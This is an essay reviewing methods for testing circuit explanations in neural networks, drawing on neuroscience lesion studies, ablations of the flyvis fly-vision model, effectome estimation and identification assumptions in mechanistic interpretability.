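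Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had imagined a similar failure. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with faulty displays share damage to the video card. She learns that the card is necessary for the display, but not how the computer works.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled the code, for instance by making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. They would also have looked for adders if they had had a theory predicting that processors contain them. Interpretability researchers can already control the task, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they checked their addition features against a full table of sums.

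### What the critics changed

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, attribute part of the problem with lesion studies to damaging one element at a time. They evolved a small network that played Space Invaders moderately well, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections made little difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion.

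A neuron that can no longer limit its own activity may disrupt the rest of the network more than a missing neuron would, because it can still send misleading signals. Transcoder features could behave similarly. If two features normally cancel each other's side effects, removing one may do more harm than removing both.

Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore removed many combinations of elements and calculated each element's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average change in performance when element $i$ joins a group $S$ of intact elements:

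$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all elements and $v(S)$ is the score with only $S$ intact. Suppose either of two neurons can earn 10 points alone, and both together also earn 10. Removing one costs nothing, so single lesions suggest that neither matters. The Shapley value credits each with 5. In the real network, there were too many combinations to try them all, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 came out as the most important.

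They conclude that single lesions give biased results, but single lesions and Shapley values measure different things. Lesioning neuron 0 alone still shows that the otherwise intact network can do without it. The Shapley value averages over heavily damaged networks, whose behaviour may be a poor guide to normal operation. Like any ranking, it also does not show what the neuron computes.

Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, objects to using a microprocessor as the test subject and argues that trained networks resemble brains more closely, because their units add up weighted inputs and learn their connections. Lindsay also sees an advantage in not knowing a trained network's algorithm in advance, because a researcher who already knows that a chip contains adders may wrongly credit the method with finding them. Lindsay would instead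 judge a method by whether its account of the network survives new experiments designed to test it.

That standard suits attribution graphs, which can't be checked against a known correct answer. It still needs to be paired with tests on systems that are already understood, because an explanation can pass several experiments and still be wrong in a way that none of them tests. The toy networks of Olah and of Lange and colleagues exposed errors of this kind in transcoders.

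Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, returned to the chip to build a reference set of causal links. They disturbed each distinct transistor and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle, a window short enough to exclude most indirect effects. In one stretch of activity, only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs had a causal link. They then trained a network on half of the chip to recognize these links from undisturbed activity alone. On the other half, it did significantly better than Granger causality. This shows that disturbances can provide a reference for judging weaker methods, but it can't show that they reveal the chip's design, because even a complete list of which transistor affects which does not identify the ones that form an adder.

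Lillicrap and Kording (*What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, 2019) suspect that a trained network may have no compact description beyond its architecture, learning rule and training objective. If so, a short circuit diagram would leave out much of what the network does, no matter how good the tests were. Lindsay replies that some description shorter than a list of all the weights should exist, and that failing to find one after a serious search would also be informative.

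### Ablating every connection in a simulated fly

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested circuit-finding methods on flyvis, a simulation of the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Its wiring follows the fly's connectome, and training on film clips set its remaining 734 parameters so that it estimates how the image is moving. Its 604 adjustable connections, each representing all the synapses from one cell type to another, are few enough to remove every one in turn.

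Dhawan did this in ten of the 50 published versions of flyvis, for two responses to moving patterns. If $M$ is the strength of a response, the effect of connection $j$ is

$$e_j = \frac{M_{\text{intact}} - M_{\text{without } j}}{M_{\text{intact}}}.$$

Dhawan then asked how well attribution, which is much cheaper, could predict these effects. The better of the two methods tested was edge attribution patching, which extrapolates from the slope of the response at the intact network:

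$$\hat{e}_j \propto w_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j} - \langle \nabla_x M,\, r_j\rangle .$$

The first term estimates what happens when the connection's strength $w_j$ falls to zero. The second corrects for any signal $r_j$ that the researcher puts in its place. That signal could be zero, the connection's average activity on other films, or its activity during the other response.

| Replacement assumed by the attribution | Replacement used in the ablation | Rank correlation, first and second response | AUROC | Precision in the top 20 |
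|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Zero | Average on other films | 0.19, 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Average on other films | Average on other films | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Zero | Activity from the other response | 0.28, −0.03 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Activity from the other response | Activity from the other response | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the true top 20 ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. It exceeded 0.91 for both methods in every comparison, yet 34% to 56% of the connections in attribution's top 20 did not belong there. This can happen because unimportant connections far outnumber important ones. With an AUROC of 0.97, an important connection ranks on average below 3% of the 584 unimportant ones, or about 18, which is enough to push many important connections out of the top 20.

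The rank correlation collapses because setting a connection to zero removes its constant background along with its variation, while replacing it with its average removes only the variation. Suppose one connection carries a signal of 5, of which 4 is constant background, and another carries a signal of 2 with an average of zero. Setting them to zero removes 5 and 2, so the first looks more important. Replacing them with their averages removes 1 and 2, so the second looks more important. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different quantities.

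This affects how to interpret the correlation of 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found between influence in their graphs and the effects of ablation. Their edges measure a feature's contribution relative to zero, and they ablated features to zero, so the prediction and the test used the same baseline. The result is weak evidence of how well the graphs would predict the effect of replacing a feature with its average. Dhawan's ten networks are far smaller than a language model, and Dhawan applied attribution directly to them, without a transcoder that could add errors.

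Knowing the true effect of each connection on its own was not enough to identify a circuit. Dhawan kept the connections with the largest true effects, set the rest to zero and tested the network on eight clips. Reproducing the intact network's response on six clips took a median of 320 of the 604 connections, so connections with small individual effects evidently matter in combination.

Dhawan found much smaller circuits by replacing the other connections with their average activity on the same film. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only three of those circuits contained any path from the eye to the output. The averages had put information about the film back into the network, so the circuits themselves contributed little. Attribution graphs are open to a similar objection, because the error terms and attention patterns stored in a local replacement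 model also come from a run on the same prompt.

Versions of flyvis with the same wiring and task also differed in how much they relied on T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors. When Dhawan silenced the output of these cells, 40 of the 50 versions passed at most two of the eight clips, but two versions still passed six. Silencing them also removed eight of the 34 cell types that the model's output stage reads, so the deficits may partly reflect lost output rather than lost computation. The variation resembles that in the lobster circuits of Prinz and colleagues and suggests that a circuit found in one trained model may not hold for the same model trained again.

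### Learning causal strengths from stimulation

A fly's connectome shows the routes by which its neurons can affect one another, but not how strongly they do so in the living animal. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring those strengths, called the effectome, by using lasers to stimulate neurons at random.

Recording alone won't do, because an unseen third neuron may drive both members of a pair. Suppose a laser $L$ and an unseen input $Z$ both drive neuron $X$, and $Z$ also drives neuron $Y$:

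$$X = L + Z, \qquad Y = \beta X + Z.$$

If $X$ has no effect on $Y$, then $\beta = 0$. Yet the two neurons still rise and fall together, and with equal variation in $L$ and $Z$ an ordinary regression would estimate $\beta$ at 0.5. The experimenter controls the laser, so it is independent of $Z$, and comparing its relationship with each neuron gives the right answer:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(L,X)} = 0.$$

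Statisticians call $L$ an instrumental variable. It works only if the laser affects $Y$ through $X$ and by no other route.

The fly has around ten billion possible pairs of neurons, too many to estimate one by one. Only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues first assume that unconnected neurons hardly affect each other, then revise that assumption where the data contradict it. In a simulated brain, laser stimulation alone gave estimates too noisy to be useful, even with the most data they tried. Adding the connectome as a starting assumption recovered most of the variation in how strongly neurons truly affected each other. However, they built the simulated strengths from an altered version of the same connectome, and the effects in a living fly may match its wiring less closely. They also expect the strengths to change with the state of the nervous system.

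Researchers who study language models can record everything and set any value directly, so they don't need a laser to deal with unseen inputs. Their interventions must still meet the condition placed on the laser, which is that it affects the outcome only through neuron $X$. When a researcher subtracts a feature's decoder vector from the residual stream, the vector corresponds to the laser and the feature to neuron $X$. But the original model has no separate unit for the feature, and any neuron that reads part of the vector will respond, whether or not it is involved in the feature's supposed function. A change in the answer is evidence about the feature only to the extent that the effects through unrelated neurons are weak.

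In their proposal, Pospisil and colleagues treat the wiring diagram as a first guess about causal strengths and correct it with experiments. Researchers could make better use of attribution graphs by likewise treating each edge as a first guess and revising it after disturbing the original model, instead of reporting the graph as drawn along with a few successful tests.

### Passing a test and identifying a mechanism

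Economists expect a paper that makes a causal claim to state the assumptions under which its data would establish that claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability papers should do the same. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." A validation test shows what changed when a researcher intervened, but identification requires a reason why that change points to one mechanism and excludes others.

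In work by Makelov and colleagues, patching the direction that seemed to represent a known feature changed a model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. The first result alone would have seemed to confirm that the original direction represented the feature.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, trace how such claims outrun the evidence. Suppose a researcher patches a set of components $S$ and the output changes. This shows that intervening on $S$ is sufficient to shift the output. Papers often go on to call $S$ "the mechanism", which implies that the behaviour needs $S$ and that no other set would do. For a particular input $x_0$, necessity means that

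$$y_{S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0),$$

or in words, that the output would have been different with $S$ switched off.

Joshi and colleagues class this as a counterfactual claim, which they consider largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a neural network. A researcher can run $x_0$ twice, once with $S$ intact and once with $S$ set to zero, and compare the outputs, which is impossible with a patient. The researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed, such as the attention patterns, and the result may depend on that choice. It is harder to show that $S$ is unique, because no number of experiments on $S$ can rule out a different set that would pass the same tests.

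Their argument about learned features applies directly to transcoders. Let $r$ be an encoder and $q$ a decoder. For any reversible transformation $a$,

$$(q\circ a)\bigl(a^{-1}\circ r(x)\bigr) = q(r(x)),$$

so the transformed features reconstruct the data exactly as well as the originals. If one feature stands for speech and another for music, their sum and difference would do equally well. A sparsity penalty favours the unmixed pair when only one is active at a time, since the mixed pair would then need two active features. But several sparse solutions can score about the same, and the low overlap that Shabalin and Piotrowski found between transcoders trained from different starting points shows the problem in practice. Joshi and colleagues' remedy is data in which the underlying concepts vary enough, and independently enough, to rule out mixtures.

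Both papers tried to measure how common these gaps are. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This proportion depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use without intending a causal claim.

Lin and Liu first examined ten papers. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a validation score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, three separated the two only in part, and two kept them separate. The five include Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's paper on transcoders. But Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the practice is.

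In the larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. Lin and Liu call this result robust, but it is weaker than that because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section in the main text would not appear. Under a strict rule, the coders found that 19 papers used a validation score in place of assumptions, and under a lenient rule they found 26. Their agreement on this point was modest, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

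The argument doesn't depend on the counts, and a paper can state its assumptions without a separate section. For an attribution graph, the assumptions would include at least that the features correspond to something the original model uses, that the intervention would not have changed the error terms, and that the disturbance acts through the chosen feature. An intervention can succeed even when any one of these is false. In Olah's toy network, for example, subtracting the false feature removed the output just as subtracting a true one would have.

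### Where the comparison with brains holds

Researchers can record the activity of a whole artificial network and undo any ablation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this degree of access and control as "simply not possible in biological systems." In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah urges researchers to exploit such advantages "as ruthlessly as possible."

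These advantages make some of neuroscience's compromises unnecessary. Researchers who study animals usually damage only one area because each combination needs more animals. The pruned graph for the acronym "DAG" has 55 nodes and therefore 1,485 pairs, and running a model 1,485 times on a short prompt takes little compute. Testing every pair would catch simple backups and cancellations that single ablations miss, and researchers could test random samples of larger groups to look for the rest. Language model studies that report only a few successful single interventions therefore leave out tests that would have been practical to run.

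Even on a computer, an experiment may not repeat exactly. Tiny rounding differences between runs changed the ranking of flyvis's least important connections, so Dhawan ran every intervention three times and trusted only the larger effects.

Attribution graphs also have a problem that lesion studies don't. A surgeon who removes part of a finch's brain may misunderstand what that part does, but it is a real part of the system being studied, as were the transistors in the chip design that Jonas and Kording tested. A transcoder feature belongs to a second network, which researchers also use to carry out the intervention and often to measure its effects, so the same error can affect both the hypothesis and the test. Meeting neuroscience's standard is therefore not quite enough, and some evidence must also be obtained independently of the transcoder.

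Flyvis illustrates the risk of testing only a model and not the system it represents. Real flies turn in response to a certain motionless pattern of light and dark gradients, as if it were moving. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 versions of flyvis would produce the same illusory motion signal, and that the signal would reverse when the pattern did. None met both conditions. Ablating all 604 connections reveals a great deal about flyvis, but only experiments on flies can show whether the fly works the same way. Those experiments are slow and expensive, whereas the equivalent check on a language model is inexpensive because the original runs on the same computers as its replacement.
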